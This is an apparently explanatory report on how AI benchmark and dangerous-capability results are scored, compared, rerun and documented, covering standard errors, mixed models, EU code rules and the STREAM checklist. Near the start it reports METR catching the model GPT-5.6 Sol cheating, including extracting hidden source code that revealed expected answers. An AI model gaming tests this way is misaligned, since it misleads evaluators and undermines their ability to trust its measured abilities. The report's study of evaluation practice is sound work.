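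In agent tasks, it is hard to decide what counts as success. Coding benchmarks usually accept any solution that passes automatic tests. *AgentLens* (2026) examined how eight models reached their solutions on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classed 10.7% of the passing attempts as "Lucky Passes", which involved disorderly work such as blind retries or missing checks. Some models moved by as many as five places when ranked by the quality of their work instead of their pass rate. Answer keys can also be wrong, as the Princeton researchers found in tau-bench. Epoch AI warns that when a second language model does the grading, the choice of that model can have a sizable effect on scores.

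The largest effect of a scoring decision comes from METR (2026), which tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than it caught any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

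When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, it estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left no data for several especially informative long tasks. Estimates from the same set of attempts thus differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR considers none of them robust. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

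### Chance

Suppose Developer A's model answers 42 of 100 items correctly and Developer B's model answers 50. If the items are a random sample of the questions that the writers might have asked, a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a score p on n independent items, each either right or wrong, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

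The standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58/100), or 4.9 percentage points, for A's model and 5.0 points for B's. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or about 7 points. The 8-point gap is barely more than one standard error. Two equally capable models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from roughly −6 to +22 points.

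With 1,000 items and the same percentages, the standard error is 1.6 points for each score and 2.2 points for the difference. The interval for the difference now runs from about 4 to 12 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may have many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%, which would make the true standard errors roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

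Comparing the models item by item can recover much of the lost precision. Suppose both models solve the same 40 of the 100 items and fail the same 48, while A's model alone solves 2 and B's model alone solves 10. The totals are still 42 and 50, but the models differ on only 12 items. Hard items lower both scores together, so they no longer add noise to the comparison. The standard error of the difference falls from 7 points to 3.4, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 14.6 points, which excludes zero.

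Pairing reduces the standard error more when the two models tend to fail on the same items. If A's model had solved 20 items that B's had not, and B's had solved 28 that A's had not, the totals would be unchanged and the standard error would stay near 7 points. These cases can't be distinguished from the two totals alone, so a paired comparison requires both developers' results for each item.

### Chance in a rerun, and what mixed models add

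Two teams testing the same model on the same items face a different problem. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions that could have been included.

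A score of 42% on 100 items has a standard error of 5 points as an estimate of generalized accuracy, which includes the luck of which questions the writers chose. In a reproduction, both teams use the same questions, so their scores should differ only because the model is inconsistent from one attempt to the next. If the model reliably solves the same 42 items and fails the other 58, a second team with the same set-up should also get 42%. A score of 50% would then suggest that the set-ups differ, although an 8-point gap between two models tested on separate samples of 100 questions could easily be chance.

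Models are more inconsistent on some tasks than others. When Batzner and colleagues reran WikiFact, a HELM test of factual knowledge, their scores matched the official ones on roughly 92% of the questions, a level of agreement they consider consistent with random sampling. For agents on SWE-bench Verified, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single-run scores could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. Reported improvements of 2 or 3 points on that benchmark may therefore be noise.

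Evaluators can reduce this noise by giving the model several attempts at each question and averaging the scores. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Two attempts per question then cut the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the score still depends on which questions were selected.

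The main statistical tool in NIST AI 800-3 is the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability p that a model answers an item correctly follows

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item.

The analysis uses a mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and treats the item difficulties as random draws from a wider population. Results from many AI models help establish which items are hard, which makes each ability estimate more precise. Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower confidence intervals. Simple averaging also made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide, which could lead a team to dismiss a real discrepancy between two runs as chance.

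Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of AI models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On a test of whether arguments are logically valid, they were less consistent on each question. Rerunning the logic test would probably change more individual answers than rerunning the table problems, even if the average stayed near 83%.

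*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's item-by-item comparison of two models to any number of models. It uses a closely related statistical model that reproduces Miller's results for two. The paper applies this method to six language models, which form 15 pairs, on 1,497 shared questions. The usual 5% threshold allows a false difference in one of every 20 comparisons between equal models, so an analyst who ignores the number of comparisons may well find a ranking where there is none.

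This precision requires further assumptions about the data, which evaluators can only partly check. A mixed model also cannot correct a fault that affects every item. If a host returned only empty answers, the analysis would count the failures as evidence of low ability. Confidence intervals have the same limitation. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic leaderboards until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

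The evidence is more reassuring for simple question benchmarks. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs for a selection of leading models and found no significant difference for any of them. The comparison could miss small differences, because a score of 80% on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points, but it makes gaps as large as the one on MMLU unlikely for those models.

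### Errors and different questions

One way to sort these differences is by what a team would do if it learned the cause. If a team found that its host had returned empty answers or ignored the reasoning setting, or that the answer key was wrong, it would withdraw its score and run the test again. More careful work removes errors like these.

ARC Prize can keep both of its scores for Astra because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal support, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with clear labels. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the higher score is usually more relevant, because someone trying to misuse a model has an incentive to use the best scaffold available. A general-interest ranking of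 models might reasonably use the lower one.

Typical and best performance can be even further apart. If an agent succeeds in 70% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. A developer worried about an attacker who can keep trying should use the 99.8% figure, at least if failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. A company that wants to let the agent work unsupervised should use the 17% figure. The 70% average is a poor guide for either purpose. It also doesn't show whether the agent fails predictably, a distinction the Princeton researchers consider important: an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably.

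Some score differences are hard to classify as either errors or choices. Anthropic's strictest memory limit ended attempts over brief surges in memory use, so relaxing it at first corrected a fault. Relaxing it further changed which abilities the test rewarded. METR's estimates for Sol are even harder to classify. Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model can solve software tasks within the rules, but an attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with software skills it may not have, although finding hidden source code is a skill that matters in a cyber evaluation.

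## Why do developers rerun tests instead of relying on each other's results?

Developers most often rerun a test because they have a new model that nobody else has tested. They also have good reason to be wary of scores they did not produce, because set-ups differ. This and other reasons, such as different safety thresholds and doubts about how hard someone else tried, matter mainly when another organisation's result could replace the developer's own. Some of these reasons appear in industry guidance, and others are inferences from how companies behave.

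### New models

Developers are cautious about carrying results over even between versions of their own models. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that some developers were trying to test a checkpoint saved during training and then use automated measurements to confirm that later training hadn't changed the model too much. The Forum considered these techniques not yet reliable. Applying a competitor's result is much harder to justify, because a developer knows far less about the competitor's model than about its own.

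This reason is weaker for models behind the frontier. Developers typically skip the full assessment for a model they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad measures of ability. If a model is slightly better than one already tested, the need for new tests depends mostly on how close it is to a threshold. A developer may accept a small improvement without further testing when the model is far below the threshold, because even a large measurement error would not put it over. Close to the threshold, a few extra points on a benchmark could reflect real progress towards a dangerous capability, so the developer needs to test the model itself.

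### Different thresholds

Two developers can agree on a measurement but disagree about whether it warrants stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common concerns, but coverage varied. Google DeepMind's policy included harmful manipulation, OpenAI's did not, and Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

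The thresholds for biological risk also differed in whom the model would have to help, what it would have to help them do, and what baseline its help would be compared with.

| Policy and threshold | Who gets help | With what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | No stated baseline |
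| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Causing additional harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people of medium skill | A novel threat for experts, a known one for the others | No stated baseline |

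These are the 2025 wordings, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR quoted.

Developers set different thresholds, which is a good reason not to adopt a competitor's verdict. If Developer A announces that its model is "below our biological threshold", Developer B learns little about how the model would fare under B's policy. But A's measurements might still be useful to B, because a virology score doesn't change when someone compares it with a different cutoff.

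Sometimes, though, the threshold affects the design of the test. In an uplift study, researchers must decide who takes part and what tools the control group may use. OpenAI's definition calls for a control group with tools available in 2021. If A gave its control group a recent chatbot, the study would probably find less uplift, and B couldn't correct for this afterwards. B could reuse the result only if A's participants and control group also suited B's threshold.

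### Weak elicitation

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports on models from spring 2025, gives several examples of the second problem. In one, Anthropic measured 0.21 for its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7 on a subset of RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, which is 0.30 above Anthropic's score for the same model and ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models.

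Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. According to the critique, the reason was presumably weaker elicitation, but Anthropic may have had a good explanation that it didn't give.

Meta's cyber tests are a clearer example. Other researchers redid some of them with better elicitation, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. The model still did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, according to the critique, but Meta's tests had not been good enough to show this, so a developer that relied on the 5% would have been right only by luck.

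The critique describes its examples as cherry-picked, so they show that large errors occur but not how often. In METR's comparison, only seven of the twelve policies included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities, which is another reason for caution.

Developers can accept someone else's finding that a model is dangerous more readily than a finding that it is safe, because weak elicitation usually lowers scores. A low score from an unknown team is therefore poor evidence of safety. A high score is more trustworthy because it shows that the model can do the tasks, unless the model cheated or had seen the answers.

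Even a sound result can become outdated, so running the same test again six months later can be worthwhile. Users often discover better prompts and tools soon after a model's release, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers add a safety buffer or treat results as valid for a limited time.

### Conclusions without an explanation

The main complaint in AI Lab Watch's critique is that companies published scores without explaining why those scores implied safety. OpenAI reported results from four biology tests for its model o3. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI said was reaching saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it.

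Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its biology tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. The critique is less severe about Google DeepMind's cyber results, which it considers low enough to suggest safety, but still objects that the company gave no threshold.

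The companies have a partial defence, because interpreting test results takes expert judgement. The Frontier Model Forum says one of the hardest parts of an assessment is deciding what level of performance meaningfully lowers the barriers to harm, and it reports no consensus on how to estimate risk from even a realistic simulation. AI Lab Watch also accepts that some decisions may be better justified than the published summaries suggest. However, competitors have only the summaries, so they can reuse the scores but can't check the judgement used to reach a decision from them.

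Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun treating their newest models as past the thresholds for help with known biological threats, so neither has to argue that a model can score well on virology tests and still be safe at those thresholds. Deciding whether a model has passed the next thresholds, for novel weapons, still depends heavily on judgement. Google's 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon also still drew a complaint about unexplained scores.

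Regulation has also begun to address the problem. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to explain in detail to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. They must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to what the critique recommended. But the full document goes to the regulator, and competitors may see only a summary with sensitive details removed.

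### Responsibility, rivalry and timing

A developer has to answer for its decision to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies typically name decision-makers who are formally responsible for accepting the remaining risk. These decision-makers may well want to question the people who ran a test, which is difficult if the testers work for a competitor.

Developers that sign the EU code must conduct evaluations themselves. They may use competitors' results as background, since the code mentions market analyses of other models, but they must still test their own. They must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which a score copied from a competitor's system card would not come with.

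Responsibility doesn't explain every rerun. OpenAI relied on the security firm Irregular for one of its cyber tests of Astra and still made the release decision itself. A decision-maker needs enough access to check the work, and a contractor can offer this more easily than a competitor can.

Competitors also have reasons to report selectively. A company benefits if its model looks capable to customers and safe to regulators, so it has little commercial reason to search hard for dangerous abilities or to publicise a test that went badly. AI Lab Watch gives an example from Anthropic, which stated for Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered its LAB-Bench biology test a valid way to rule out dangerous capabilities. For Claude 4, Anthropic reported that its models were below the test's threshold but did not repeat the warning. The omission is a fault in how Anthropic presented the result and is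 not evidence that the score was wrong.

It is harder to tell how much distrust of competitors drives reruns. The Frontier Model Forum mentions technical obstacles, such as inconsistent benchmark set-ups, but an industry body would probably not publish its members' suspicions of one another.

Developers can have reason to rerun tests even when they trust each other's results, because the results may arrive too late. Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, which doesn't help a competitor that must make its own decision that week. Running a test may be quicker than waiting for someone else's report. In 2025, the Forum estimated that mostly automated comparisons take a few days and that closer tests of models near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The EU code describes 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. A developer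 that waited for an outside team to finish before starting its own tests could add weeks to its schedule, so it makes sense to run both at once.

### What a rerun costs

Rerunning a simple question benchmark is cheap. Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of reproducing about 230,000 results in their database, each for one model on one benchmark. They assumed 1,000 questions per benchmark, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question.

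With a cheap model and no second model to grade the answers, each result costs 1.8 cents and the whole database about $4,100. With a mid-priced model and a 60% allowance for grading, each result costs 96 cents and the database $221,000. With an expensive model, each result costs $1.60 and the database $368,000. The researchers consider the lowest figure unrealistic.

Given these totals, people who study thousands of models have good reason to share results, but a developer testing one model has little reason to borrow a score that it could measure for $1.60.

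But 20 tokens of output is only enough for a short answer. If a reasoning model produces 10,000 tokens per question, 1,000 questions cost about $250 at the researchers' highest price of $25 per million output tokens. Agent tests cost more because the model processes its growing history again at every step. If one attempt uses 2 million input tokens at $5 per million and 50,000 output tokens at $25 per million, it costs $11.25. One attempt at each of ExploitGym's 869 challenges would then cost about $9,800, and ten attempts at each would cost about $98,000. The token counts in both examples are assumptions, and real tests could use far more or far fewer.

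Actual costs are hard to compare because evaluators underreport them, as Batzner and colleagues point out. Their own estimate excludes agent tests, reasoning models, repeated runs and human labelling, which they expect would raise the total by orders of magnitude. The scaffold also affects the cost. On CocoaBench, a test of general digital agents, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy with the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but Codex cost less and was faster on average. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent for both Claude models compared.

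The most important tests probably cost more in people than in tokens. The EU code lists a PhD or three years of work in a relevant field as examples of suitable qualifications for an evaluation team, and few people have that experience in both virology and AI testing. While these experts are repeating a study for one developer, they are unavailable for a new one.

Developers can save the most effort by reusing results that took a lot of human work and don't depend closely on one model, such as SecureBio's human baseline for its virology test. The Frontier Model Forum considers uplift studies so resource-intensive that repeating them for every model may be neither feasible nor informative. It suggests researchers might instead run them periodically to measure risk across the field, then apply the findings to representative models.

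Reuse could also make results easier to compare, because every developer would refer to the same trusted result. But a mistake in that result would mislead all of them. Deliberately repeating tests can catch such mistakes, as the second round of tests on Meta's model did.

### When a rerun is worth the money

A simple calculation can help a developer decide whether to check a borrowed result. Let p be the chance that the result is wrong enough to change the decision, q the chance that a rerun reveals the error, L the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and c the cost of the rerun. Rerunning pays when

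p × q × L > c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 2%, q is 50%, L is $50 million and c is $200,000. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 million = $500,000, which is $300,000 more than the cost, so the developer should rerun the test. If only one number changes, the rerun would cost more than it is expected to save when p falls below 0.8%, q below 20% or L below $20 million, or when c rises above $500,000.

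| Change from the illustration | Expected saving | Cost | Rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Score is far from the threshold (p = 0.2%) | $50,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Rerun copies the original set-up (q = 10%) | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |
| A wrong decision is easy to undo (L = $10 million) | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Rerun delays the release (c = $1 million) | $500,000 | $1 million | No |
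| Far from the threshold, but disaster is possible (p = 0.2%, L = $10 billion) | $10 million | $200,000 | Yes |

The value of p depends on the decision as well as the quality of the test. If a developer will apply strong safeguards whatever the score, an error in the score can't change that decision, so p is close to zero. This may be true of another virology test on a model its developer already treats as High.

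The value of q depends on the kind of rerun. A team that had reproduced Meta's cyber test with Meta's prompts and tools would probably have got about 5% again. The other researchers found the problem because they used better elicitation. A faithful reproduction is good at catching mistakes in how someone ran a test or calculated the score, but a replication with a new set-up is more likely to catch weak elicitation. If that is the developer's main worry, a replication can be the better choice even if it costs more.

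Repeated checks gradually become less valuable. In the illustration, if the first rerun finds no error, the chance that the original result is wrong falls from 2% to

(0.02 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 1.01%.

A second independent rerun would then save about $253,000 on average, still more than it costs. If that also found nothing, the chance of error would be about 0.51%, and a third rerun would save only $127,000 on average, so the developer should stop after two. However, if both reruns used the same faulty software, the second would add much less than calculated here.

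The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose a rerun wrongly contradicts a correct result 5% of the time, and each false alarm costs $5 million in delays. That adds an expected cost of 0.98 × 0.05 × $5 million = $245,000, which reduces the net benefit of the first rerun from $300,000 to $55,000.

The decision also depends heavily on whose losses L includes. If a released model helped someone cause a disaster, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own legal and commercial losses would set L too low and rerun too few tests. With L in the billions, nearly every rerun seems worthwhile, but the developer still has to decide whether it could find more problems by using the same money and experts on a different test.

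### The EU rule on similar models

The EU code lets developers do less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter.

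The rule applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for biology but not for cyber. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The developer using the rule has "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
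- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then match or fall below the reference model in risk and benchmark scores, apart from minor differences. The developer must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information and justify its use of the rule to the AI Office.

A developer that meets these conditions can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model to monitor that risk after release, and it may not have to publish a summary of its report. Developers must still evaluate their own models, even those similar to a model already tested, but they can choose methods appropriate to the model and the risk. A developer could argue that lightweight benchmarks are appropriate for a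 similar model, and so avoid another uplift study.

The rule's wording doesn't limit it to a company's own models. A developer with a competitor's model parameters and the other information needed for a full assessment would have sufficient visibility, but the code doesn't explicitly require all of this. It also requires a safety margin for missing information about the reference model, which would make little sense if developers always had to know everything about it. A developer could therefore try to rely on a competitor's model by citing detailed reports and outside evaluations, but with no assurance that the AI Office would agree.

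Open-weight models seem the most promising references because anyone can download the parameters and run new tests, though a competitor may still lack details of the training data or safeguards. Models from before July 2025 are the easiest to use because they don't need to have completed the code's assessment, but a new model that scores no higher than one of them is now well behind the frontier.

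The code allows comparisons with other companies' models much more readily when the concern is theft. If anyone has publicly released the parameters of a more capable model, a developer doesn't have to follow the code's security requirements for its own model, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

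## What must be recorded for others to reproduce a result?

A second team can reproduce Developer A's score of 62% on its virology benchmark only if A recorded who ran what, on which model version, when, and how they derived the score. This record, called the result's provenance, covers the steps from the questions to the reported score, and a gap at any step limits what the second team can do.

### From the questions to the score

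A has to record the item set and its version, because authors often correct or extend a benchmark after publishing it. Without the version, the second team can't be sure it is asking the same questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three-part version numbers, where the first part is for significant design changes, the second for smaller additions and the third for bug fixes. The date can matter too, because the correct answers to some questions change over time. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, gives the example of asking who the current Prime Minister of Canada is.

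One product name can cover several checkpoints, so the name alone doesn't identify which one was tested. If the first team doesn't record the checkpoint, a second team that gets a different result can't tell whether the reproduction failed or the two teams tested different models. If the first team also doesn't record whether safeguards were on, the second team can't tell how many of the wrong answers were refusals.

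The second team needs the exact version of the harness and scaffold code, usually identified by a commit hash, a label for one saved state of a program. The International Network also wants evaluators to record which company served the model, because hosts can run the same model with different context lengths or at reduced numerical precision. Without these details, the second team has to rebuild the software from a description. If it then gets 55%, it can't tell which component caused the gap.

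The record of elicitation should include each change the original developer made to the prompts or settings, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings the developer rejected. Others can rerun the test with only the final prompt, but they can't tell from it whether the developer tried two prompts or two hundred. They also can't tell whether the developer picked the best prompt using the same questions it later used for the reported score, which would inflate that score.

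A should also report its limits on tokens, time and attempts. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) says that draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. If A doesn't report such limits, the second team can't tell whether the model failed a task because it was unable to do it or because it ran out of tokens, time or attempts.

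The raw outputs are the model's full answers and, for an agent, everything it did with its tools. A second team can use them to regrade the answers without running the model, or to find the exact questions on which two runs disagree, rather than comparing only totals. Regrading also requires the answer key, the marking scheme and the identity of the grader, including the version and prompt of any grading model, because the same answer may get a different mark if any of these change.

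Finally, A has to list the questions and answers it excluded and explain how it calculated the summary number. A second team that doesn't know the exclusions can't work out what the 62% is a percentage of. Even with every graded answer, it could get a different number by combining the attempts differently.

Some of these gaps are easier to repair than others. If A forgot to report the temperature, the second team can try several values and see which comes closest to A's result. Nobody can recover answers that A deleted or a checkpoint it no longer has, so A should keep both even if it doesn't plan to publish them.

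### The STREAM reporting standard

The most detailed checklist for publishing such information is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM is a guide to writing system cards for human readers, unlike the data formats that let software compare results. For each of its 28 criteria, a system card earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a whole point for meeting a fuller version. The information must appear in the system card itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline reported only in the original benchmark paper.

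Three criteria concern threat relevance. First, the developer describes the capability the test measures and the threat it relates to, including the type of attacker. Second, it states which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. Third, it gives an example question and answer, with dangerous details removed, and says whether the example is typical.

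Nine criteria cover **test construction and grading**. Three apply to every test: the number of items and how the developer chose any subset, the answer format and scoring method, and how experts wrote and checked the answer key. The developer must point out departures from the benchmark designer's recommended method. If people grade the answers, the developer also describes who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed. If a model grades the answers, the developer names it, describes its instructions and reports whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another model. Multiple-choice tests don't need these details about human or model graders.

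Under the three elicitation criteria, the developer identifies the model versions it tested and estimates how they differ from the released one. It lists the safeguards in place and any attempts to get around them. It also describes its prompts, sampling settings, tools, scaffold, extra training and resource limits. McCaslin and colleagues consider a phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" much less informative than a description of the data and methods.

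**Model performance (3 criteria).** The developer reports suitable summary scores, usually the mean and the maximum. The maximum is useful because a single dangerous answer can matter even if the average answer is harmless. The developer gives a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. It reports results under substantially different conditions, such as with and without a search tool, or states that it didn't test any.

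**Baselines (5 criteria).** If people took the same test, the developer reports their number, qualifications and recruitment; their scores and any differences in the version they took; and their time, resources and incentives. If nobody did, the developer explains why and offers another comparison. Comparing a weaker model with a frontier model can be acceptable, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that as the reference models improve, the comparison can conceal a worrying absolute level of ability.

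Under the five interpretation criteria, the developer states its conclusion, the evidence for it, and what results would have changed its mind. It predicts how much the model might improve with better tools and prompts over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for an open-weight model. It also reports how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements about the results.

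A second team trying to reproduce a result most needs the information covered by the criteria on grading, elicitation and performance. The other criteria matter more for reusing the result, because they help readers judge whether the score supports a decision. None of the 28 criteria requires developers to publish raw outputs or the exact version of their code, so a system card could meet every criterion and outsiders could still be unable to regrade any answers. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed card may not be enough for replication, because the model version, scaffold or test may be private.

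### Three system cards compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they reported without its guidance. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately and all three authors then settled disagreements, but only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The authors also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

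They counted 23 criteria, presumably because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives. A test with human graders doesn't need the three criteria for model graders, and a test with a human baseline doesn't need the two for tests without one.

Eight of the 23 criteria were each fully met by at least one report for at least one test. Another eight were partly met at best, and no report met the remaining seven even partly. Individual tests were reported less well than these totals suggest, because different reports met different criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its version of ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

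All three companies missed several criteria, including giving an example question, fully describing elicitation and stating specific results that would have changed their conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest that security and commercial secrecy may explain some of the missing elicitation details. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving out an example question, since a developer can remove the dangerous parts. Anthropic's report, for instance, covered a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple recall or planning.

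The companies also reported different facts about SecureBio's virology test, the VCT, though all three used versions of it. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. They note that one of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, because the virologists took a harder version of the VCT than Gemini did.

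That difference in format also affected OpenAI's result. When OpenAI asked for one correct answer per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested the two models with its recommended format, in which the model must pick out all the correct statements, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models were close to the highest score it allowed. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned departing from it, but anyone comparing the 59% with a later VCT score needs to know which format OpenAI used.

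Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they did not measure a trend. OpenAI's 2026 system card for Astra improves on the o3 report by using the harder VCT format, but its description of the test still omits some of the conditions. One card is not enough to show whether reporting has improved across the industry.

### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to publish their own advice, though little of it is binding. NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. It is voluntary and covers AI agents as well as language models. The International Network's July 2026 guidance still links to the January draft, so the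 document may not have been finalised.

The International Network wrote its document for third-party evaluators and based it partly on NIST's draft, so the two shouldn't count as independent endorsements of the same practices. The Network's document leaves agent tests, uplift studies and expert assessments to other guidance. For the tests it does cover, its list of records is closer than STREAM's to what a second team needs. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's answers and of any grading model's decisions, together with the model version, host, commit hash and all settings. They should also label each run as debugging, development or final test.

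The Network distinguishes between grading answers and generating them. Evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from the grading. The prompts and settings used to generate answers can vary if the aim is to measure the best each model can do. A prompt that works well for A's model may work badly for B's, in which case using it for both would underestimate B's. If the aim is to test the effect of a particular prompt, evaluators should hold the prompt and settings constant.

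The record matters more when prompts can vary between models. An evaluator could spend three weeks improving prompts for one model and an afternoon on another, and readers could not tell from the scores alone. A reproduction is simpler in this respect because the second team has to copy both the grading and the generation settings.

To detect a badly configured host, the Network suggests that evaluators first check whether their results on exploratory questions roughly match the developer's published scores. This check seems too weak, because the Network also suggests using only two to five exploratory questions, which would reveal only severe faults. If evaluators also keep adjusting their set-up until it matches the developer's score, agreement would be much weaker evidence that the score was right.

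The EU's requirement has more force for developers that sign its code of practice. As the International Network notes, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity broadly means that the result reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, and external validity means that it holds under real-world conditions. The chapter's definition of reproducibility refers to the same evaluation conditions, so a developer that hasn't recorded them will struggle to demonstrate it. The random samples that developers must give the AI Office can't replace this record, because the required minimum of five is far too few to recompute a score.

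ISED also advises recording the evaluator's relationship with the developer, which a purely technical record would miss. A second team can rerun the test without this information, but readers need it to decide how much checking the result needs. NIST has drafted a voluntary standard for AI documentation, NIST AI 300-1, and reports that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expect standardized documents to take less time and expertise to write and read.

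### Results before and after safeguards

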